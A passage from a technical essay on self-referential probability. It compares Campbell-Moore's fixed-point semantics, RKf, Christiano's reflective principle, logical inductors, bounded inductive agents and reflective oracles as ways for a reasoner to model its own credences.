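Another way out is to add variables that stand for whole sentences to the operator language. If "for some p, …" counts as true whenever some sentence in place of p makes it true, these variables function as a truth predicate, and self-reference returns. Campbell-Moore also shows that an operator together with a truth predicate can express everything that a type-free probability predicate can. If we replace "the probability of A is at least r" with "the probability that A is true is at least r", the least fixed point gives the same results.

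Even a designer who doesn't need these generalisations has to handle Alice's case. Her boss's rule is a fact about the world, and anyone can add it to an operator language as an axiom. Campbell-Moore points out that the same problems then arise as in the richer language.

A typed hierarchy doesn't help either. Let P₀ be Alice's credence in ordinary facts, and P₁ her credence in ordinary facts and in claims about P₀. The boss's rule mentions only P₀, so P₁ applies to it, and Alice can be certain of it. If P₀ of the promotion is at least 1/2, Alice is certain of that by introspection, so P₁ of the promotion is 0. If it is below 1/2, P₁ of the promotion is 1. P₀ and P₁ should give the promotion the same probability, since both are supposed to be Alice's credence, but then both cases are contradictory. If they give it different probabilities, we have to ask which of them the boss is responding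 to.

A further objection is that we could assign probabilities only to grounded sentences, whose truth ultimately rests on facts that involve neither truth nor probability. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024) mentions this as a question for future work and compares the excluded sentences to the sets that measure theory leaves without a size. But whether a sentence is grounded can depend on facts that the reasoner doesn't know. In Campbell-Moore's example, a candidate, Smith, says he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says that day. Smith then wins, so his remark was about itself. To enforce the restriction, a designer would need an account of which sentences are grounded, and the least fixed point is one of the main ways to provide one.

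### Ideals that no program can compute

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, developed in the 1960s, is the best-known example of a standard that nobody can implement. Its ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. No program can compute the resulting probabilities exactly, because some candidate programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them. AIXI, the ideal agent that stands outside its environment, builds on the same idea.

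Solomonoff's ideal is still informative, partly because it can be approximated. Running more programs for longer raises the estimated probability of the data towards the correct value and never past it. Smaller versions of the predictor also keep much of what makes the ideal good. Suppose a predictor takes a weighted average of the forecasts of a few thousand programs, one of which has a weight of 1/1,024. The average gives any sequence of data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this program gives it. If we score forecasts by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they give the data, the predictor can never fall more than 10 points behind the program, however long the sequence gets.

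A system can also approximate the strong Kleene fixed point by stopping its construction early. Later stages never undo earlier verdicts, so any verdict the system has reached is one the finished construction would also give. Campbell-Moore proves that every sentence expressible with operators settles after finitely many stages, depending on how deeply it nests truth and probability, and that the verdict matches the ordinary semantics for operators. The standard therefore changes nothing in cases designers already know how to handle. Each stage can still involve infinitely many sentences, so stopping early does not always make the work finite.

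A system that stops early also cannot distinguish sentences that have not settled yet from those that never will. Closing off counts unsettled claims about probability as false, so closing off after the first stage in the coin model would lead to the conclusion that heads does not have a probability of at least 1/2. Revision sequences are harder to approximate because the probabilities of some sentences, such as δ, never converge over the finite stages.

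The main weakness of the comparison with Solomonoff is that Campbell-Moore's theorems include nothing like the 10-point guarantee. They show which verdicts are compatible, but not that a reasoner predicts or decides better as its verdicts get closer to the fixed point. An engineer choosing between two imperfect self-models therefore can't conclude that the one closer to the semantics is better.

The semantics can still serve as a test of specifications. Campbell-Moore suggests using self-referential sentences as a stress test, reasoning that a theory of probability that still works when they are present is robust. Before anyone tries to build a system, the test could show a designer that no system can meet all the requirements. This use doesn't depend on getting close to the ideal.

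### Introspection with a truth predicate

The requirements of full introspection and the probability axioms together fail the test. The semantics is more useful to designers if it also provides a replacement that keeps most of what they wanted.

Ordinary introspection goes from a claim, such as that P(φ) is at least r, to a statement about that claim. It uses the sentence "P(φ) is at least r" in its first half and only mentions it, in quotation marks, in its second. Johannes Stern, who studied a similar problem about necessity, proposed that only a truth predicate should take us between using a sentence and mentioning it. On one popular view, truth predicates exist for this purpose, because calling "snow is white" true is just a way of saying that snow is white.

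Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal*, applies Stern's idea to introspection. If T means "is true" and corner quotes form the name of a sentence, the two halves of the principle become:

T⌜P(φ) ≥ r⌝ → P(⌜P(φ) ≥ r⌝) = 1

T⌜¬(P(φ) ≥ r)⌝ → P(⌜¬(P(φ) ≥ r)⌝) = 1

In words, if it is true that the probability of φ is at least r, or true that it is not, the reasoner is certain of whichever is true.

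As the account of closing off showed, this version does not apply to π. Reaching the old contradiction would take an extra step, from "P(π) is not at least 1/2" to "it is true that P(π) is not at least 1/2". We can't take that step for granted, because the liar paradox shows that no consistent theory of truth in classical logic can let us infer every sentence from the claim that it is true and vice versa.

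Campbell-Moore proves that the new principle holds at every fixed point for exactly those collections of worlds that represent introspective reasoners. Roughly, these are the collections in which each world gives all its weight to worlds that share its distribution. She takes this match as a very strong argument for her formulation, which could otherwise look like an ad hoc way of avoiding one bad case.

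However, the new principle provides no self-knowledge about π, the sentence the designer needed help with. In the coin model, π has the range [0, 1], so its probability is not above 0 and not below 1. Both denials hold in the closed-off model, but the construction never settles them, so the reasoner is not certain of either. A machine that stored the range [0, 1] could look it up, so the semantics describes a reasoner who knows less about herself than this machine does about itself, much as in Spencer's challenge about credal sets. A defender can reply that this ignorance only affects unsettled sentences, and that the reasoner knows her credences in all others.

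### Reasoning from axioms

Emmy can't carry out a construction with infinitely many stages, but she may be able to use axioms that hold in every model the construction produces. Campbell-Moore provides such a system. In addition to classical logic and Peano arithmetic, it has:

- axioms for truth that follow the strong Kleene rules, for example that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true
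- an axiom that no sentence is true together with its denial
- axioms connecting truth and probability, for example that "P(A) is at least r" is true exactly when P(A) is at least r
- axioms for probability, which include the law that the values of A and B add up to those of "A and B" and "A or B"
- a rule that if one can prove that B is true whenever A is, then B is at least as probable as A.

Her thesis shows that one can add the new version of introspection as another axiom. The system then yields answers to the questions about π in a few lines. The following derivation, reconstructed from her axioms, takes π to be the sentence "P(π) is not at least 1/2".

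1. Suppose that not π. Then P(π) is at least 1/2, and by the axioms connecting truth and probability, it is true that P(π) is at least 1/2. By introspection, the reasoner is certain of this, which amounts to being certain of "not π". The probabilities of π and "not π" then add up to at least 3/2. The axioms rule this out, since the two sentences are never true together. Therefore π.
2. Suppose that π is true, in the sense of the truth predicate. By introspection, P(π) is 1, which contradicts the first step. Therefore π is not true.
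3. Suppose that "not π" is true. Then P(π) is at least 1/2, which also contradicts the first step. Therefore "not π" is not true either.
4. Since π is provably not true, it is trivially provable that "0 = 1" is true whenever π is. By the last rule in the list, π cannot have a lower value above that of "0 = 1", which is 0. The same goes for "not π", so the range of π is [0, 1].

This supports the claim that limited reasoners can use the semantics, since four short steps replace an infinite construction. Strangely, though, Emmy has proved π and also proved that π is not true and that the lower end of its range is 0. If she became certain of everything she proved, she would give π probability 1 and contradict her theorem.

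#### Why completeness needs an infinite rule

Campbell-Moore's axioms are sound, which means that one can't use them to prove anything that fails in one of her models. To make them complete, so that one can prove everything that holds in all the models, she adds the ω-rule:

From φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on for every whole number, infer that φ(x) holds for all x.

The rule has infinitely many premises, so no machine could finish checking that it applies. Campbell-Moore needs it because all her models contain exactly the ordinary whole numbers. The usual axioms of arithmetic also allow models with additional "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones, and some of these might count as codes of sentences that nobody could write down. Adding more ordinary axioms would not solve the problem because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and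 whose axioms a program can list leaves some truths about the whole numbers unproved, and those truths hold in all of Campbell-Moore's models.

Without the ω-rule, Emmy's conclusions remain sound, but there are some truths she cannot derive. This gap concerns arithmetic more than probability. The axioms for truth and for its connection to probability do not use the ω-rule, and once we assume the ordinary whole numbers, they hold at every world exactly when the model comes from a consistent fixed point.

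#### Keeping classical probabilities instead

Cieśliński and colleagues take the opposite view of what a reasoner should believe about her own theorems. Their basic system, RKf, gives every sentence a single probability and includes the rule of necessitation, which allows her to infer from a proof of A that A has probability 1. They argue that whatever follows from the principles of rational credence is a necessary truth, and so deserves certainty.

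Because RKf is consistent, neither π nor its negation can be proved in it. A proof of π would give π probability 1, which would make π false. A proof of "not π" would give π probability 0, which would make π true.

| | Campbell-Moore's axioms | RKf |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a sentence | a number or a range | a number |
| Everything provable has probability 1 | no | yes |
| Introspection as an extra axiom | consistent, if restated with a truth predicate | inconsistent |
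| π | provable | neither provable nor refutable |

RKf also conflicts with principles that look even safer than introspection. One is that your credence in A, supposing that your credence in A is a, should be a. Bas van Fraassen considered this uncontroversial. Cieśliński and colleagues refute it with a sentence λ equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 1".

The claim that your credence in λ is 1 is equivalent to the denial of λ. Suppose you give this claim positive probability. Conditional on it, van Fraassen's principle makes you certain of λ, but the claim implies that λ is false. So you must give the claim probability 0, which means your credence in λ is 1. This proves the claim, so by necessitation you must be certain of it, which contradicts giving it probability 0.

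No consistent extension of RKf can prove the general statement that everything provable in that extension has probability 1, although necessitation applies to each proof individually.

All of RKf's theorems are true on an interpretation with the ordinary whole numbers. A stronger system, RKσ, which adds countable additivity, has no such interpretation. In RKσ, one can prove that 0 has a certain property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, and also that not every number has it. RKσ is still consistent because no finite proof combines all those cases, but the ω-rule does combine them, so adding it would produce a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as ordinary inconsistency and recommend RKf.

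### What a designer could take from this

For a designer who accepts the whole argument, its main use is to rule out certain requirements. She should not require a system to be certain of all its own credences, and if she wants classical probabilities and necessitation, she should also give up van Fraassen's principle. Sentences that never settle should get a range of values instead of being forced to a single number. She still has to choose between Campbell-Moore's axioms and RKf, and so between a restated form of introspection and certainty about whatever the system proves.

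A designer who used Campbell-Moore's axioms would also have to keep the system's proofs from automatically changing its credences. Campbell-Moore lets π stand for Alice's promotion, on the assumption that everyone involved is certain of the boss's rule that Alice won't be promoted if she is confident she will be. Alice could then prove that she will be promoted, but she would lose the promotion if the proof made her confident.

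Alice also can't use a range of [0, 1] to decide whether to accept the job elsewhere, and Campbell-Moore's axioms provide no way to revise that range when she hears about a new boss. The axioms contain no conditional probabilities, and Campbell-Moore doubts that one could add a good definition of them to the strong Kleene construction.

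## The case that bounded learning makes the semantics unnecessary

Alice's trouble starts when she knows her own credence exactly. If it is 1/2, her boss won't promote her, but she can work this out only if she knows it isn't slightly less. If she knows only that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, she can't tell what the boss will do, and a credence of about 1/2 seems sensible.

People don't know their credences to infinitely many decimal places, and neither does a program that must estimate its own output before it finishes calculating. One can therefore argue that type-free semantics solves a problem that arises only for a reasoner with exact self-knowledge, which no real reasoner has. A limited reasoner is always slightly wrong about itself, and a slight error is enough to remove the contradiction that exact self-knowledge produces. On this view, designers need a theory of how such a limited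 reasoner learns.

### Certainty about intervals

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 how a small error can remove the contradiction. They were dissatisfied with theories that leave some sentences neither true nor false. In an excerpt printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they object that such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many undefined sentences there are. Many properties that matter for self-reference become undefined along with the paradoxes. They preferred to give every sentence a probability and to weaken introspection. Their principle covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

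a < P(φ) < b → P(⌜a < P(φ) < b⌝) = 1

If the reasoner's credence lies in an open interval, meaning one that excludes its end points, she is certain that it does. If her credence in φ is 0.3, she is certain that it is between 0.29 and 0.31, and that it is between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The principle doesn't make her certain that it is at least 0.3, because every open interval around 0.3 also contains smaller numbers.

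The reasoner can now avoid the contradiction about π by giving π a credence of exactly 1/2. Any other credence still leads to the contradiction, because she is certain which side of 1/2 her credence is on. At exactly 1/2, she doesn't know which side it is on, and she gives "P(π) is below 1/2" probability 1/2 as well, since that claim is equivalent to π.

Other thresholds work the same way. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner's credence in it is 0.3, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that her credence is slightly below 0.3.

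This deals with one sentence at a time. Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem to show that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Take all the assignments that obey the probability axioms and give probability 1 to the axioms of the background theory, such as Peano arithmetic. A mixture of two such assignments is another one, and so is the limit of a series of them.
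2. For each assignment p, list every true statement about p of the form "P(φ) is between a and b".
3. Call an assignment q a partner of p if q gives probability 1 to everything on p's list. Every p has at least one partner, and a mixture of two partners of p is also a partner of p.
4. If a series of assignments converges to p, and their partners converge to q, then q is a partner of p. This step needs open intervals. If p's value for φ lies strictly between a and b, so do the values of all assignments close enough to p.
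5. Under these conditions, a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment is its own partner. It is certain of everything on its own list, as the principle requires.

The probability that p's partners give π can be graphed against the probability that p gives it. If p gives π less than 1/2, its partners all give π probability 1, and if p gives π more than 1/2, they all give it 0. This is the same jump that left the recomputing rule without a fixed point. But if p gives π exactly 1/2, its list leaves open which side of 1/2 the probability is on, so its partners can give π any value from 0 to 1. These values fill the jump with a vertical line, which passes through the point where both probabilities are 1/2.

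The proof shows that an assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. No program could compute one, because every assignment in step 1 respects all the logical consequences of arithmetic. According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), no computable probability function on the sentences of arithmetic can be logically omniscient in this way. The reasoner described so far is therefore still unbounded, even though she is slightly wrong about herself.

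### What the small error costs

The reasoner's error about her own credence can be smaller than any positive fraction. Cieśliński and colleagues argued against van Fraassen's principle using a sentence λ that is equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 1". If P(λ) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so of λ, which would make P(λ) equal to 1. So P(λ) must be 1. She is therefore certain of λ, and so certain that her credence in λ is below 1, but she is also certain that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on.

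No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these, so the reasoner must believe that her credence is infinitesimally below 1, although it is exactly 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this sentence to prove that every assignment satisfying the principle gives probability 0 to the theories in which numbers behave like ordinary numbers. The proof uses countable additivity to get from certainty about each of infinitely many claims to certainty about all of them. With only finite additivity, one can define a measure on the ordinary theories that satisfies a version of the principle.

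Another problem is that the reasoner can't believe she satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* distinguishes the outer principle, which is a fact about the reasoner, from the inner principle, which states the same thing in her own language. It shows that if the outer principle holds, she must give probability 0 to the claim that her credences obey both the probability axioms and the inner principle. The sentence λ shows why. She is certain that P(λ) is below 1. But if the inner principle were true, she would be certain of that fact, and P(λ) would be 1. This kind of self-model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate about each credence and still rule out a correct description of itself.

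Weakening the principle again may avoid this. The weaker principle would require only that the reasoner's average estimate of each credence be correct, so her estimates could be spread widely.

Theories of truth have similar drawbacks. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay co-written by Abram Demski, considers a logic in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. The liar sentence gets the value 1/2, and a fixed-point theorem provides consistent values for any finite collection of paradoxical sentences. An infinite list that Greg Restall devised in 1994 is still a problem, much as McGee's sentence is for stable sets, and the essay proposes adding infinitesimal degrees of truth to handle it. But the logic allows only operations whose output varies continuously with their input, so one can't add a connective that means "has a truth value of exactly 0", which the essay accepts as a real compromise.

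The error doesn't help with sentences that support themselves either. In the handstand example, credences of 0 and 1 still satisfy Christiano's principle, and the error adds 1/2 as a third consistent answer, because at 1/2 the student doesn't know whether she has reached the threshold.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* makes a stronger case for bounded learning because it describes a process that a computer can run. A program called the deductive process proves theorems one after another. Each day, a second program sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the second program's credence in the sentence.

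The trading criterion judges these prices by whether traders can exploit them. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. The value of its holdings depends on how the open questions turn out, so it is calculated each day under every assignment of truth values consistent with what the deductive process has proved by then. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these assignments, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

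For example, suppose a certain kind of sentence sells for 60 cents, and the deductive process always proves such sentences five days later. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $3 at risk and makes 40 cents a day forever, so a logical inductor must eventually raise the price.

This approach is attractive partly because it needs no special semantics. In a type-free theory, P is a new symbol, so the semantics must define when "P(φ) is below 1/2" is true. But an inductor's prices are the outputs of a program, and arithmetic can already describe what a program does. "The price of φ on day 100 is below 1/2" is true or false, just as a claim about the hundredth digit of pi is. The language of arithmetic can also generalise over all sentences, so it has much of the expressive power that Campbell-Moore wanted from a type-free predicate.

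The theorems about self-knowledge apply to series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can efficiently write down. Choose an interval from a to b and a series of margins δₙ that shrinks to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on each day n:

- if the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the inductor gives a probability above 1 − εₙ to the claim that the price is inside it
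- if the price is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the inductor gives that claim a probability below εₙ.

These are the two halves of introspection with a margin of error. Near the ends of the interval, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Similar results hold for future prices. An inductor's current price for a sentence comes to match its expectation of the sentence's later price, so it doesn't expect the price to move in a particular direction. It also learns a kind of self-trust. Conditional on a sentence's later price being above 0.95, its probability for the sentence is at least about 0.95.

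Self-trust resembles van Fraassen's principle, which λ refutes, but the margin of error again prevents a contradiction. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its price next month is below 0.5. Conditional on that price being exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a very low probability. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives it a probability of roughly 0.5. The theorem uses the second kind of condition, counting cases near the threshold partially, with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

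Logical inductors can also revise their prices on new information, which Campbell-Moore's axioms provide no way to do. Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence consistent with its theory produces another logical inductor.

### How the market prices an undermining sentence

Let πₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2". There is one such sentence for each day.

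Suppose the price of πₙ on day n is 45 cents on infinitely many days. Each of those πₙ is true, so a trader can buy a share for 45 cents and eventually collect $1. If the trader waits for the deductive process to settle one bet before making the next, it never has more than 45 cents at risk, and its gains grow without limit. If the price is instead 55 cents on infinitely many days, each of those πₙ is false, and a trader can profit by selling shares that will pay nothing. The criterion rules out both possibilities. The same reasoning applies to any fixed distance from 1/2, however small, so the price must converge to 1/2. The general theorem covers any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 1/2.

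The definition of a logical inductor requires that the size of a trader's trades vary continuously with the price. This rules out a trader that buys whenever the price is below 1/2 and sells whenever it isn't. Such a trader would earn at least 50 cents a day on these sentences at any price, so if it were allowed, no logical inductor could exist. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and trade smaller amounts in between, with no trade at 50 cents. Traders with narrower and narrower ranges keep pushing the price closer to 1/2.

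Continuity also allows a program to find the prices. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines more and more traders into one large trader, then looks for prices at which this trader can't gain. To show that such prices exist, *Logical Induction* uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because trades vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The program searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

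Once the price of πₙ is very close to 1/2, the truth of πₙ depends on decimal places that no efficient trader can predict. If an efficient test showed that the price was more likely below 1/2 than above it, traders using the test would buy and push the price up. With a threshold of 0.8, the sentences must look about 80% likely to be true, since traders pay about 80 cents per share. The fraction of these sentences that have been true so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, although the theorem behind this doesn't guarantee that it converges. Leitgeb's revision sequence also produced 1/2 for π while π's truth value kept changing, but there the frequency converged.

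Suppose Alice's boss bases a decision on Alice's credence at noon on Friday. Until then she can hold a credence close to 1/2, and on Saturday, after hearing the result, she can move to 0 or 1. Her new credence can't undermine itself because the boss has already decided. However, the theorem applies to an infinite sequence of such Fridays and implies nothing about any particular Friday.

A more serious worry is that the inductor's ignorance depends on what the definition allows traders to do. The algorithm's prices are exact fractions stored in the program's memory. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price of πₙ and see whether it was below 1/2. A program that looked up the price as soon as it was set would have this information immediately, and if it then corrected the price accordingly, it would be back in Alice's position. The inductor avoids the contradiction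 because its price for πₙ on day n doesn't use that look-up. This is defensible, since a calculation can't use its own result before it has finished. But it means the paradox doesn't go away just because a machine is small or slow, and the designer has to decide when the machine may consult its own memory.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends this approach for a program that must estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before it can prove anything. In his version, the logical inductor's traders trade shares in the sentence "the opponent cooperates". This extends logical induction to reasoning about other agents, but he doesn't offer a new theorem about self-reference.

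### A sentence about the limit

Each πₙ refers to the price on a single day, and the deductive process can eventually determine that price. An inductor's prices converge, so every sentence φ has a limit price P∞(φ), and these limit prices obey the probability axioms. Since arithmetic can describe each day's prices, it can also describe their limits, and the diagonal lemma yields a sentence π∞ equivalent to "the limit price of this sentence is below 1/2".

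The theorems in *Logical Induction* let us work out what the inductor does with π∞, assuming that the background theory is Peano arithmetic and proves nothing false.

1. If arithmetic proved π∞, the price would converge to 1. Then π∞ would be false, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood.
2. If arithmetic refuted π∞, the price would converge to 0. Then π∞ would be true, and arithmetic would have refuted a truth.
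3. So arithmetic neither proves nor refutes π∞. By a theorem called non-dogmatism, the limit price of such a sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. Call it c.
4. If c is below 1/2, π∞ is true, although the inductor ends up considering it more likely false. If c is at least 1/2, π∞ is false, although the inductor ends up giving it at least even odds.

There is no contradiction, and π∞ has a definite truth value, but the inductor's error is now permanent. No bet on π∞ ever pays out, so the argument that the price of πₙ tends to 1/2 doesn't apply to c.

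The inductor may not even have accurate beliefs about c. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether there is an inductor for which arithmetic proves that the limit prices exist, and whose price for each sentence comes to match its expectation of that sentence's limit price. The existence of such an inductor doesn't follow from the results about future prices, because the limit may not be computable.

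Garrabrant shows how an obvious attempt fails. The attempt adds an instruction to set all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever contradicts itself. Arithmetic is consistent, so this never happens, but the instruction lets arithmetic prove that limit prices exist in either case. A tautology's price converges to 1, but the inductor's expectation of that limit price converges to the probability that arithmetic is consistent, because the limit would be 0 otherwise. That probability stays below 1, since arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The inductor therefore underestimates its long-run confidence in a tautology. In the comments, a reader proposed another construction and then found a false step in the proof.

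Even an inductor that met Garrabrant's condition would not have to give π∞ a limit price of 1/2. Its probability that the limit price is below 1/2 is c, because that claim is equivalent to π∞. With probability 1 − c, the limit price is at least 1/2, so the expected limit price is at least (1 − c)/2. This expectation has to equal c, so c is at least 1/3. The limit price is also at most 1/2 if π∞ is true and at most 1 if it is false, so the expectation is at most c/2 + (1 − c), and c is at most 2/3. Garrabrant's condition thus leaves open any limit price from 1/3 to 2/3.

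Requiring the limit prices to satisfy Christiano's principle would give exactly 1/2, but it would also bring in that principle's drawbacks. Full introspection about the limit is impossible because the limit prices obey the probability axioms and π∞ undermines itself. The original conflict therefore returns in the limit, where the inductor has had unlimited time to think.

General claims raise a related difficulty. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction in arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols, but it never becomes certain that no such proof of any length exists. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that no computable method can both have consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of a generalisation once it has seen every instance. For self-models, this means that if an inductor's prices always have some property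 but arithmetic can't prove that they do, the inductor never becomes certain of it.

### Learning to act without a credence about the act

A limited agent may not need a credence in π∞, or in any sentence about itself. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that doesn't use such credences. It illustrates the problem with a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this decision, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise.

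No logically omniscient agent can choose optimally here. If it knows it will take the first option, it also knows the second is worth 1, so it takes the second. If it knows it will take the second, it also knows the second is worth nothing, so it takes the first.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

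- its estimates are not above its actual rewards on average, in the long run
- if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the total shortfall between what it promised and what it delivered in these tests must grow without limit.

In the adversarial choice, one hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 1/2. The option always pays exactly that, so the agent never gets evidence against the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 from some point on. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average, which it can only do by taking the first option almost all the time. Another hypothesis recommends the second option and promises 1. Each time the agent tests this hypothesis, it takes the second option and gets nothing, so the hypothesis's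 record worsens by 1. The agent must test it infinitely often, but can do so more and more rarely.

The contradiction disappears because the agent learns only what happens when it acts. It never needs a probability for the sentence "I will take the first option". On most days, the second option would have given a reward of 1 if the agent could have taken it while its program chose the first. But this never affects a reward, and the theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent didn't take.

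Computationally limited agents can satisfy the criterion, and this is the strongest evidence that an agent can cope with self-reference without a semantics for it. But the evidence concerns repeated decisions. Alice has one promotion and one job offer, and the theory guarantees nothing about any single choice. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify in general how a limited reasoner should best use, say, ten hours of computing time. Their criterion also leaves many outcomes possible when two such agents play against each other, because they can converge to any pattern of play in which neither gets less than it could secure for itself.

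### Whether a learner still needs a standard

A defender of the semantics can reply that these theorems presuppose a standard and so cannot replace one. The convergence of πₙ's price to 1/2 counts as a success only if we have some reason to think that 1/2 is the right price. In *Logical Induction*, the reason is that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. This standard is also an ideal, since it applies to an infinite sequence of prices, and changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the sequence satisfies it. A real machine only ever sets finitely many prices, so its behavior is compatible with the criterion however bad those prices are.

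The ideal may also be hard to use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical inductors provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. *Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. In this respect bounded learning resembles type-free semantics, since a designer would have to approximate either one.

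This reply shows that a designer needs some standard, but it need not be a type-free semantics. For dated sentences such as πₙ, the trading criterion is more informative because it singles out one number and gives a reason for it. The least fixed point gives only a range for π, and different revision rules give π different values.

The semantics does assign π∞ a definite probability. Since π∞ is a sentence of pure arithmetic, Campbell-Moore's construction settles it at the first stage, giving it probability 1 if c is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. An observer outside the system could adopt this value, but the inductor can't, because π∞ would be false if the inductor's price for it converged to 1 and true if the price converged to 0. The inductor can't get closer to the right answer without changing it, so the usual defence of an uncomputable ideal, that a limited reasoner can get closer to it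 with more effort, doesn't apply here.

The semantics is harder to replace when the beliefs are not the output of any program. Suppose an ideal reasoner's credences form a Gaifman–Snir function, meaning that her probability for every general claim depends only on her probabilities for finite collections of its instances, as the Gaifman condition requires. She would then be certain of every truth of arithmetic. Since arithmetic can't define the set of its own truths, it can't define her credences either, as *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows. Talking about them requires a new symbol, and a type-free semantics provides one, with rules for when sentences containing it are true. A machine's own credences are always the output of a program, so it can describe them without such a symbol. It needs the semantics only if it must reason about what such an ideal reasoner would believe.

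## Reflective oracles as self-models for agents that predict one another

A machine's credences are the output of a program, and so are the actions of any other machine it has to predict. This suggests a middle course between type-free semantics and bounded learning. One can still look for a fixed point, but only for the probabilities of programs' outputs rather than for those of all sentences in a language.

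The game of matching pennies shows why it is difficult for agents to predict one another. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not help, because players that consult it are no longer ordinary programs. There is also no definite move to predict. If the first player were sure to choose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, and the first would foresee that and switch.

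*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a different imaginary device, which gives each of two such players the other's probability of choosing heads, so neither has to run the other's code.

### What a reflective oracle answers

Take programs that can toss coins and consult a shared device O. A query to O consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it means "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" O returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may itself consult O, so some queries are about O's own answers. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every fraction p and every program M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1:

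- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes with probability 1
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers no with probability 1.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer at random with any bias. Each answer is independent of earlier ones, even when a program repeats a query.

A program can use O to find any of these probabilities to any desired precision. It first checks whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then whether it exceeds 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on, halving the interval each time. Ten queries leave an interval of width 1/1,024. But no number of queries can establish that a probability is exactly 1/2, since O could give the same answers for a probability slightly above or below 1/2.

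The proof that reflective oracles exist resembles the proof of Christiano's theorem and uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It works with tables that list the probability of a yes for every query and the probability of a 1 for every program, rather than with probability assignments to sentences. O may give any answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold, and this freedom serves the same purpose as the open intervals in Christiano's theorem.

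### The program that does the opposite

Let C be a program that queries O about whether C outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. (A program can refer to its own code by a technique much like the diagonal lemma.) Let a be the probability that O answers yes. Then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. Suppose 1 − a is greater than 1/2. Then O must answer yes for certain, so a = 1 and C never outputs 1. This contradicts the supposition.
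2. Suppose 1 − a is less than 1/2. Then O must answer no for certain, so a = 0 and C always outputs 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − a is exactly 1/2, and a is 1/2 as well. At this point O may answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

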